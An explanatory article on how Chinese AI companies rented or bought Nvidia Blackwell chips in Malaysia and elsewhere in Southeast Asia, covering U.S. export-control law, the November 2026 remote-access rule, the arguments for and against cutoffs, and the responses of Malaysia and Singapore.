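# Chinese AI companies' use of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia and U.S. export controls

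## Blackwell chips, rented computing and U.S. export licences

Blackwell is a generation of artificial-intelligence chips designed by the American company Nvidia. U.S. export controls bar Chinese companies from importing the chips into China, but until November 2026 the companies could use chips located in Malaysia over a network. Many did so there and in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, by renting computing power or working through intermediaries. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required licences for much of this remote use. People disagree about whether the United States should permit such use, how much computing the Chinese companies obtained, whether they obtained it lawfully, and whether some of the chips were later sent to China.

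### From chip to data centre

A Blackwell chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Running a neural network is mostly this kind of arithmetic. According to Nvidia, each Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, joined by a link fast enough for them to work as one processor. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, mainly in Taiwan.

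Nvidia sells the chips in several forms. The B200 goes into servers, usually eight to a server. The GB200 is a module that joins two Blackwell GPUs to one general-purpose processor, and 36 of these modules fill a GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs. Nvidia markets the rack as one giant GPU because of how its chips are wired together. In an eight-chip B200 server, by Nvidia's specifications, each chip exchanges data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, while all eight share a connection to the outside network that runs at 0.8 terabytes per second. A chip can therefore exchange data about 18 times faster with a chip in the same server than with one in another server, so engineers try to keep the busiest exchanges inside one server or rack.

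Large models need thousands of these chips because one chip would take far too long. A very large training run might require about 10^26 arithmetic operations. A B200 performs at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need some 1,400 years. A cluster of 32,768 GPUs, the size Nvidia assumes when it compares Blackwell's training speed with the previous generation's, would take about 16 days at the theoretical peak. In practice it would take longer, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

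Running one copy of a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, but still several. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so one copy barely fits on six chips, leaving little memory for users' conversations. Each copy can serve only a limited number of people at a time, so a popular service runs many copies.

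### Who takes part in a deployment

Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC makes it. A server maker assembles chips, memory, power supplies and cooling into servers or racks. A data-centre owner provides the building, electricity and network connection. The chips inside often belong to another company, such as a neocloud, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The company that rents them is the tenant. A lender, usually a bank or a group of banks, finances much of the construction and equipment and relies on the rent for repayment.

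A hypothetical deal shows how these parties can be spread across seven countries or territories. Nvidia, in California, designs the GPUs, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A server maker assembles the racks in Mexico and ships them to a neocloud registered in Singapore. The neocloud buys the racks with a loan from a Japanese bank and installs them in a Malaysian company's building in Johor, the Malaysian state nearest Singapore. It rents the computing to an AI developer in Shanghai. The developer's engineers log in remotely, upload data and code, train a model in Johor and download the result, so only data crosses the Chinese border.

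This division of roles is normal in Southeast Asia. According to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), companies built 16 per cent of live data-centre capacity in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for their own use, compared with 48 per cent in the United States. The other 84 per cent in ASEAN is colocation, in which an owner rents space and power to tenants. The owners include American private-equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with links to China, and they borrow mainly from banks. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) for the region's data centres since 2023, of which ASEAN banks supplied 31 per cent, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent. A U.S. rule about Chinese tenants can therefore affect a Malaysian landlord, an American fund and a Singaporean bank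 at once.

Land and power were major reasons the data centres were built in the region. Singapore has long been its hub for undersea cables and finance, but it is short of both land and power, and its government held back new data centres from 2019 until 2022. Developers went next door, to Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, where sites were cheaper and signals still reached Singapore in a few thousandths of a second. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU B200 system at up to about 14.3 kilowatts, so the cluster of 32,768 GPUs could draw nearly 59 megawatts, before the power for cooling the building. Political neutrality also helped, because the governments of the four countries do business with both Washington and Beijing, and American, Chinese and local companies could all build there. Until November 2026, a buyer in these countries with no Chinese parent generally needed no U.S. licence for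 the chips.

### What U.S. export control covers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the U.S. rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting advanced AI chips under the EAR in October 2022. Its stated reason, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is that China could use the chips, and AI models trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

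BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three events that can trigger the EAR. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, which can happen without the item leaving its building. In the invented deal, sending the racks from Mexico to Malaysia is a re-export. If the neocloud later sold them to another company in Johor, the sale would be an in-country transfer. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) explains that an American item remains under the EAR no matter how many times its owners resell it.

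A licence is BIS's permission for such a transaction. Many items under the EAR don't need one. Whether a licence is required depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and what for. Under the headquarters test for AI chips, which dates from November 2023, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever it operates. The same test applies to Macau and to every other place in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what someone will do with the item. Many of these requirements depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller who avoids asking an obvious question may still have knowledge in this sense.

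BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips that are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. The rule's advanced computing version covers a chip on the control list if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as a production machine, is itself the product of such technology. It applies to shipments to any destination in the world. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026 even as it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing chips worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). U.S. law therefore covers a shipment of Blackwell servers from Taiwan to Malaysia.

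### Total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, BIS measures their speed. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or the larger size if they differ. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

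The formula includes the bit length because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. Without it, a manufacturer could make the same chip look fast or slow by choosing a different format. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's score varies by format, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, but BIS uses the "dense" speed, which assumes that it skips none.

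Nvidia lists the eight-GPU B200 server at 72,000 trillion sparse operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and half as many dense operations. That is 4,500 trillion dense operations per second for each chip, and multiplying 4,500 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 36,000. The GPUs in a GB200 can draw more power and run faster. Lockwood, whose website catalogues the specifications, gives 5,000 trillion dense operations per second for each GPU, or a TPP of 40,000.

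| Chip, system or legal threshold | TPP |
|---|---|
| Score at which a chip enters the most tightly controlled category | 4,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review of exports to China since January 2026 | 21,000 |
| One B200 | 36,000 |
| One GPU in a GB200 | 40,000 |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,880,000 |
| Remote access for Chinese companies above which the November 2026 rule applies | 12,000,000 |

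The ceiling of 21,000 comes from BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS reviews applications to send chips from the United States to China case by case if the chips fall below this ceiling and a limit on memory speed, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, qualifies. Above the ceiling, BIS applies a presumption of denial, as it also does for Chinese companies abroad. The rules therefore do not formally ban Blackwell sales to China, but they require a licence that BIS expects to refuse. The last line of the table is equivalent to a little over four GB200 racks, which is small compared with the tens of thousands of chips used in a large training run.

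### Renting, buying and diversion

A report that a Chinese company "obtained" Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia can refer to any of three arrangements, which the law has treated very differently.

In a rental, the neocloud keeps the chips and the Chinese tenant uses them over a network from another country, an arrangement known as remote access. BIS long held that this was not an export. In January 2009 the agency advised that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule restricts remote access through an end-use control on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

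A Chinese group can also buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, and install them in Johor. The purchase needs a licence because the subsidiary counts as Chinese under the headquarters test, even if the servers never enter China and the group's engineers use them just as a tenant would. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after exporters asked whether the requirement still held. Sometimes an intermediary with no Chinese parent buys the servers and passes them, or control over them, to a Chinese company. The invoice then names a Singaporean or Malaysian buyer, and the legal questions are who the actual end user was and what the seller knew.

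Renting chips can closely resemble buying them. A tenant that rents every chip in a building for most of the chips' useful life, chooses the equipment and guarantees the loan has much of what an owner has, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. Lawyers disagree about how the older rules apply to such cases. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that several of the statements BIS made in November 2026 about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

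Diversion means moving chips to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. The usual allegation is that servers declared for Malaysia or another Southeast Asian country ended up in China. Under BIS's definitions, shipping an item that will pass through one country to reach another counts as an export or re-export to the final destination. Sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence has been unlawful for as long as Nvidia has sold them.

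Import records alone cannot show whether servers arriving in Malaysia are being rented out, were bought through a subsidiary, or are bound for China. To find out, an investigator needs the rental contract and the buyer's ownership records, and ultimately has to check whether the servers are still in the building.

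## American arguments for and against letting Chinese companies rent abroad

President Trump said in 2025 that sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China were off the table, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. But his administration let Chinese companies keep renting the chips abroad until November 2026. Members of Congress from both parties wanted the government to stop the rentals, while Nvidia defended them. Some researchers would allow the rentals if the cloud provider checks who the Chinese companies are, reports them to the government and limits how much computing they use.

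Officials disagreed too. The Commerce Department shelved its own draft rules, including one to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council then wrote the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued. On the day of the announcement, Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to protect relations with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

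Much of the published argument is about whether to sell chips to buyers inside China. Washington debated this in 2025 over the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and later over the H200. Only some of this reasoning applies to rentals.

### The case for cutting off access

If U.S. law blocks a shipment of chips to Shanghai but lets a developer there rent the same chips in Johor, the developer can still train the same model. Supporters of a cutoff conclude that the controls cannot achieve their purpose if they cover only shipments.

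In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China recommended treating remote access to controlled computing as "functionally equivalent to an export". Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access the way it controls shipments. The House has passed the bill. FDD Action, an advocacy group, supports it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), arguing that foreign adversaries can use the cloud to reach chips they may not buy. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of China "simply renting what they can't buy" in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

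The full argument has five premises:

1. A shortage of advanced computing holds Chinese AI developers back, and China cannot yet make up the shortage with its own chips.
2. A rented chip does the same work as an owned one.
3. The models that Chinese companies train on rented chips strengthen China's armed forces, or help Chinese companies at the expense of American ones.
4. Developers who lose the rented chips will not find an equal substitute.
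5. The United States gains more from a cutoff than it loses in sales, goodwill and Chinese retaliation.

The select committee says that Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it treats as the leading Chinese AI chip, roughly matches Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell. It says Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips largely for less demanding work. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article by a writer who toured Chinese AI companies in 2026, similarly reports that computing shortages are holding the companies back. It mentions one estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

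Few people dispute that a rented chip is as useful as an owned one. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article that sets out both sides, Tan (2026) finds rented computing more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. His exceptions are autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, for which an army needs physical possession of the chips.

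The military premise has a strong and a weak form. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued in a June 2026 committee statement that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. He was talking about subsidiaries that buy chips, but the point also applies to tenants. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* goes further, arguing that any export of advanced AI chips to China supports the Chinese military because the same AI can route a company's deliveries or an army's supplies. Someone who accepts this has little reason to ask how many chips a tenant uses or what for, and no conditions would make the rental acceptable. If only some of the benefit reaches the military, as the weaker form holds, the amount of computing matters a great deal.

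Supporters also make a commercial argument. Tan explains that if Chinese developers can use American computing to match American models sooner and more cheaply, they may win customers from the companies that spent billions developing the technology. The select committee adds that chips are scarce. Factories cannot package enough chips or make enough memory for them, so each H200 that goes to China takes parts that American and allied data centres could use. The same is true of a B200 rented to a Chinese company in Johor, if an American customer would otherwise have bought it.

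The fourth premise, about substitutes, affects how a cutoff would have to work. If BIS closed off Southeast Asia alone, Chinese tenants could turn to data centres in the United States. Tan explains that BIS has few tools there, because selling a chip to a company that operates in the United States is not an export. He thinks some Chinese companies probably rent there already, but that most prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals in both places. So would the select committee's plan, under which BIS would require licences for cloud access to controlled chips. The committee's heading for this plan is "Prohibit Chinese entities from having cloud access", and a licence requirement would come close to a prohibition if BIS expected to refuse applications. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*,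 a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that if the law covered only the rental of bare machines, a Chinese company could train the same model on a managed service, in which the provider runs the machines.

Restricting chip purchases can make renting more attractive. After BIS restated the headquarters test for chip buyers in May 2026, Asia Times quoted a Chinese columnist who suggested that Chinese companies might buy cloud services instead. That is a reason to restrict rental as well, but doing so could lead the companies to look for another way to get computing power.

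Tan also reports the argument that ending the rentals would strengthen Washington's bargaining position with Beijing. Washington has used its power over export licences to secure Chinese rare earths, the metals that go into strong magnets and many weapons. But permission to buy a chip slightly better than Huawei's is worth little to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent a much better one in Malaysia.

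### The case for leaving rentals alone

Nvidia sees the rental of its chips to Chinese companies outside China as part of a strategy to maintain American leadership in AI, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg reporting. Nvidia blames export controls for the loss of its Chinese market and has warned, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

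Trump administration officials have made a broader version of the argument. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), they believe the United States will win the AI race by promoting its technology around the world. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, writes that a country with a technological lead can either restrict access to its technology or spread it until everyone else depends on it. He prefers the second strategy for the United States.

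Applied to rentals, this argument also has five premises:

1. Chips outside China stay within reach of American law and American inspectors.
2. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to leave, which gives the United States lasting influence over them.
3. Chinese demand brings in money that supports American jobs, factories and research.
4. A cutoff would drive Chinese developers, and perhaps Southeast Asian data centres, towards Chinese chips.
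5. Whatever Chinese companies do with the rented computing, it does not harm the United States enough to outweigh these gains.

The first premise is that the EAR still covers a Blackwell server in Malaysia and that an inspector can visit the building. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and accounted for all the chips, although U.S. and Singaporean authorities continued to investigate the company. Inspections are much harder in China. In a passage about chipmaking machines, the select committee quotes a House letter saying that visits there need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted.

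The dependence argument is that renting Nvidia chips keeps Chinese companies reliant on CUDA, the platform programmers use to write software for those chips. CUDA includes large libraries of ready-made code, so an engineer can multiply two huge tables of numbers by calling an Nvidia routine instead of writing one. Over the years, a company's code, tools and staff become suited to Nvidia, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of the software. That makes it cheaper to start the next project on Nvidia too. Advocates hope this will keep Chinese money going to American suppliers instead of Chinese ones.

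Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025) says that Nvidia's CUDA software makes it hard to switch to other chips, but that this effect probably won't last. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and later moved most of its computing to other companies' hardware, chiefly Amazon's. Google now trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself. The Chinese government is telling developers to leave Nvidia, a pressure neither Anthropic nor Google faced. DeepSeek, which trains on American chips, has been adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese ones.

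The article also compares a chip to a generator, whose manufacturer cannot control what the owner powers with it, while an electricity company can raise its price or cut off the supply. This is an argument against selling chips but in favour of renting them out, which the article recommends at the end. The point about software applies to both sales and rentals, because engineers learn CUDA whether their employer owns the chips or rents them, and in either case the employer can later pay to switch away from it.

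AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that 100 of 103 AI models that Chinese developers created in 2024 were trained on American hardware. Supporters of open rental can cite this as evidence that Chinese developers depend on American chips, while the article argues that the chips are speeding up the growth of China's AI industry. Both can be true, and the disagreement is about which effect will last longer. According to a Washington Examiner article, some advocates of wider sales also argue that Chinese chips are already as good as American ones and that controls have therefore failed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of dependence, because Chinese developers would have much less reason to stay with Nvidia if Huawei's chips were equally good.

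Nvidia said in January 2026, when BIS eased H200 sales to China, that competing abroad would "support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sales of a Powerful Nvidia AI Chip to China Gets the Greenlight* (2026). Nvidia earns money when a neocloud buys the chips, not from the tenant's rent, so the revenue it would lose in a cutoff depends on whether it could sell the same chips to someone else. The revenue argument therefore conflicts with the select committee's argument about scarcity. Nvidia would lose little by turning away neoclouds with Chinese tenants if American customers were waiting to buy every chip, and if they weren't, the tenants wouldn't be depriving them of any.

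The fourth premise comes mostly from the debate over sales. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Trump administration's reasoning that a fixed limit on chip performance lets Huawei take the Chinese market as soon as it can make chips that exceed the limit. Tan extends the concern to Southeast Asia, arguing that customer checks would raise costs and might lead data-centre owners to choose Chinese chips. He adds that Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now.

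Two of the arguments Tan reports are about timing and retaliation. Washington can use a cutoff "only once", he writes. If it waits, it can still cut off China's rented computing at a more dangerous moment, whereas Chinese companies will have adapted by then if it acts early. Someone who accepts this argument might still support a cutoff later. The risk of retaliation is easier to document. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, though it was also responding to tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, on which American arms manufacturers depend.

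Tan also writes that renting from American cloud providers could benefit American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from these providers about foreigners abroad, which may reveal something about their Chinese customers' work. A Chinese company that rents from a Singaporean neocloud in Johor does not expose itself under that law, so the argument is weaker for much of Southeast Asia.

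### The case for renting under conditions

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has published work both for renting chips to China and for closing off remote access. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which first appeared at the research organisation RAND, argues that the seller of a chip does not know who uses the data centre it goes to, or for what. A cloud company that rents out the chip keeps it and can check its customers, cut them off if a threat arises and renegotiate at each renewal. If the cloud company is American, the United States also earns twice, from Nvidia's sale of the chip and from the rental.

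For this to work in Southeast Asia, four things have to be true:

1. The provider can measure how much a tenant uses and can end the service.
2. The provider can find out who the tenant really is.
3. The provider has good reason to apply the conditions, and the U.S. government can tell when it does not.
4. Some level of access is low enough to be safe and still high enough that Chinese companies will keep renting.

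The CNAS article's argument concerns companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A neocloud in Johor could depend on one Chinese tenant for most of its income and need the rent to repay its lenders, which would make it reluctant to cut off the service. The article's point about renewals is also weaker in Southeast Asia. It contrasts renewals with chip purchases, which happen only every three to four years. But according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing in contracts of five to seven years, so a renewal would come up less often than a new purchase.

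*Customer checks.* Researchers borrowed this idea from banking, where it is called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that providers with more than a set amount of chips should verify each customer and the people who ultimately own or control it, and keep records. The government could also define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who fit them. The proposal would apply export restrictions on cloud computing only to companies already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods.

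A customer check has to identify the owners, because the name on the contract may not show who they are. The Next Web, citing documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that Alibaba used Megaspeed's Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company, which was controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. Alibaba and Megaspeed declined to comment or did not respond. The arrangement may have been lawful, but a provider that checked only the shell company would have recorded a Singaporean customer.

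*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article by a CNAS visiting fellow in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that cloud providers should collect and verify customers' identities and pass them to the U.S. government. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The fellow responds to critics who call the proposal surveillance that banks already do the same without anyone reading their customers' private business. The fellow also supports cutting off Chinese customers, which would require the same checks because providers would need to know which customers are Chinese. Moolenaar and Gottheimer, who also support tighter controls, have proposed a bill on identity checks that would reduce American providers' legal risk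 when they report suspicious customers.

*Limits on training.* The answer about surveillance works because the provider reports only who its customers are. Enforcing a limit on training would require it to know something about their work. Tan says that cloud providers could monitor their customers' workloads but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. A customer can also split one training run across several data centres, so that no provider sees the total. He suggests that rules could instead target chips more powerful than ordinary services such as video streaming and storage require. A provider would then need to know only which chips the customer is using.

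*Size limits.* The proposals and rules differ in what they count:

- Tan would audit customers who pass a certain amount of computing, and would have BIS examine licence applications only for clusters larger than frontier training requires.
- *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* is about sales, and argues for keeping America's total computing ahead of China's instead of keeping Chinese buyers one generation of chips behind. A limit of that kind could count rented chips along with sold ones.
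- BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen their own remote users.
- Nvidia reportedly set a limit of its own in November 2026. Foreign cloud providers would have to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

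Nvidia's limit would not cap the amount of computing a Chinese company could rent. A large provider could rent it a huge cluster as long as the provider's other customers paid slightly more in total. The November 2026 rule does have a fixed threshold, equivalent to about 333 B200 chips. At their theoretical peak, that many chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far below the one Tan has in mind, and companies can exceed it with far less computing than frontier training requires.

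*Checks on the providers.* *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in general, says that governments that rely on computing providers must also oversee them. It recommends that providers be sufficiently independent of their customers, suggests a whistleblower scheme, and proposes making operating licences or access to the newest chips depend on compliance. Malaysia, not the United States, decides who may operate a data centre in Johor. But a neocloud there will eventually want newer chips, and BIS can refuse to license their export.

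The November 2026 rule combines ideas from two of the camps. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with the controls on shipments, as supporters of a cutoff had asked. The agency calls it a "logical extension" of existing licence requirements in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). But the rule also has a size threshold, an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and monthly reports from American companies that ship chips to five higher-risk countries without a licence. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia, which had favoured open rental, warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits.

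### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much military risk is worth accepting for how much trade. Much of it, however, depends on facts:

1. **What do the host countries and China want?** Conditions on rental are easier to apply if Malaysia and its neighbours cooperate. The hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia assumes that Beijing will allow it.
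2. **How much Blackwell computing did Chinese companies rent?** The more they rented, the more a cutoff would take away. IAPS calculates from reported figures that remote access could add about 60 per cent to China's advanced computing in 2026. Tan reports doubts about the size of individual rentals, such as one of 2,300 chips in Indonesia.
3. **Were the rentals and purchases lawful before November 2026?** If they were, only a new rule could have stopped them. If many were not, BIS could have acted under the old ones.
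4. **Did the chips stay in the region?** Both open rental and conditional rental assume that they do.
5. **What did the computing contribute to Chinese models and to the Chinese military?** The case for a cutoff needs a substantial contribution to one or the other. Supporters of open rental have to show that any harm is small compared with the gains.
6. **Does the November 2026 rule end rental or regulate it?** The answer depends on what the rule counts and on which licences BIS grants.
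7. **Can the United States enforce its controls?** A Chinese company that can hide behind a shell company can evade a ban as well as a size limit.
8. **What do Chinese companies and the region do when access is cut?** They might use fewer chips, rent elsewhere or buy from Huawei. Supporters of a cutoff are counting on the first, while Nvidia and its allies expect a shift to Chinese suppliers.

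## What the host countries and China want

BIS decides which chips may go to Johor, but only the Malaysian authorities can search a warehouse there or prosecute a smuggler. The same is true in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, so the U.S. controls depend partly on enforcement by these four governments. Malaysian and Singaporean ministers have offered to help stop smuggling and false paperwork but have not adopted the American aim of keeping advanced computing from Chinese companies. The Chinese government rejects the November 2026 rule outright.

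### Malaysia

Malaysia's main law on sensitive goods is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires permits to export, tranship or transit items on a government list. Under its catch-all clause, anyone who knows or suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that high-performance American AI chips would need a permit for export, transhipment or transit, with immediate effect. The ministry was also considering whether to add the chips to the list.

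The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not show the ministry who brought chips into the country, and it does not cover rentals, because a Chinese tenant who logs in from Shanghai moves no goods.

Malaysian regulators and customs officers lack complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers in the country, and this became a political issue after the November 2026 rule. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how the Americans expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With the list, officials could follow shipments and check that the chips had not been sent on to a restricted market.

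Johari had taken a cooperative line from the start. Two days after Washington announced the rule, he said that data-centre operators should comply with it because the chips were strategic assets (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But he said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants trading or re-exporting chips in breach of U.S. rules, and he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting because "we cannot simply accuse." The ministry also asked American officials to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia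 to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Besides checking shipments, the Malaysian government has since told the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliates, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist in November. Megaspeed denies circumventing export controls. The instruction is a considerable concession, because Malaysia has traditionally recognised only United Nations sanctions.

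Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a U.S. condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he said he would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had told President Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer the same.

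Anwar was talking mainly about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule covers chips that data centres import, so his limit and the American rule can coexist. Malaysia could accept a Chinese company's data centre in Johor while BIS refuses to license the Blackwell servers for it. Anwar expressed concern about the rule but did not say that Malaysia would resist such refusals. He said the government was flexible because it needs American investment, such as a $15 billion Google project, and that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its chip and electronics industries.

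### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act regulates the export, transhipment and transit of listed goods, and has a catch-all clause for goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The list follows multilateral regimes, in which several dozen governments agree on what to control. BIS's TPP thresholds are purely a U.S. measure, so a chip that exceeds one is not automatically controlled in Singapore. Separate customs and criminal laws punish false declarations and fraud, whether or not the goods are controlled.

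Singapore's policy on American controls follows from these laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will take "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to circumvent them or that break its own laws. He also offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in the city use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore had facilitated such a check in June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed. Singapore's own inquiry into Megaspeed concerned possible false declarations about server purchases, which would break Singaporean law even if the United States had no export controls.

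Wong distinguished between the chips that companies buy through Singapore and those they use there. Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of its revenue in 2025, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use in the country. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter it, because a firm there may order servers that travel directly from a factory in Taiwan to a building in Malaysia. Wong expected to lose some of this trade and thought the country could manage. He was more worried about chips for companies and data centres inside Singapore.

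Singaporean officials want what they call "trusted access" for those users. In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the digital and trade ministries said they were discussing with Washington how to facilitate it for Singapore companies. They added that they do not condone companies using an association with Singapore to violate other countries' laws, "including export controls". The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the day after the rule's announcement, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

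Singapore can accept limits on Chinese tenants more easily than Malaysia can, because it has little room for large data centres and much of its income depends on companies trusting its legal system. It also wants to keep American AI companies. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were setting up activities there.

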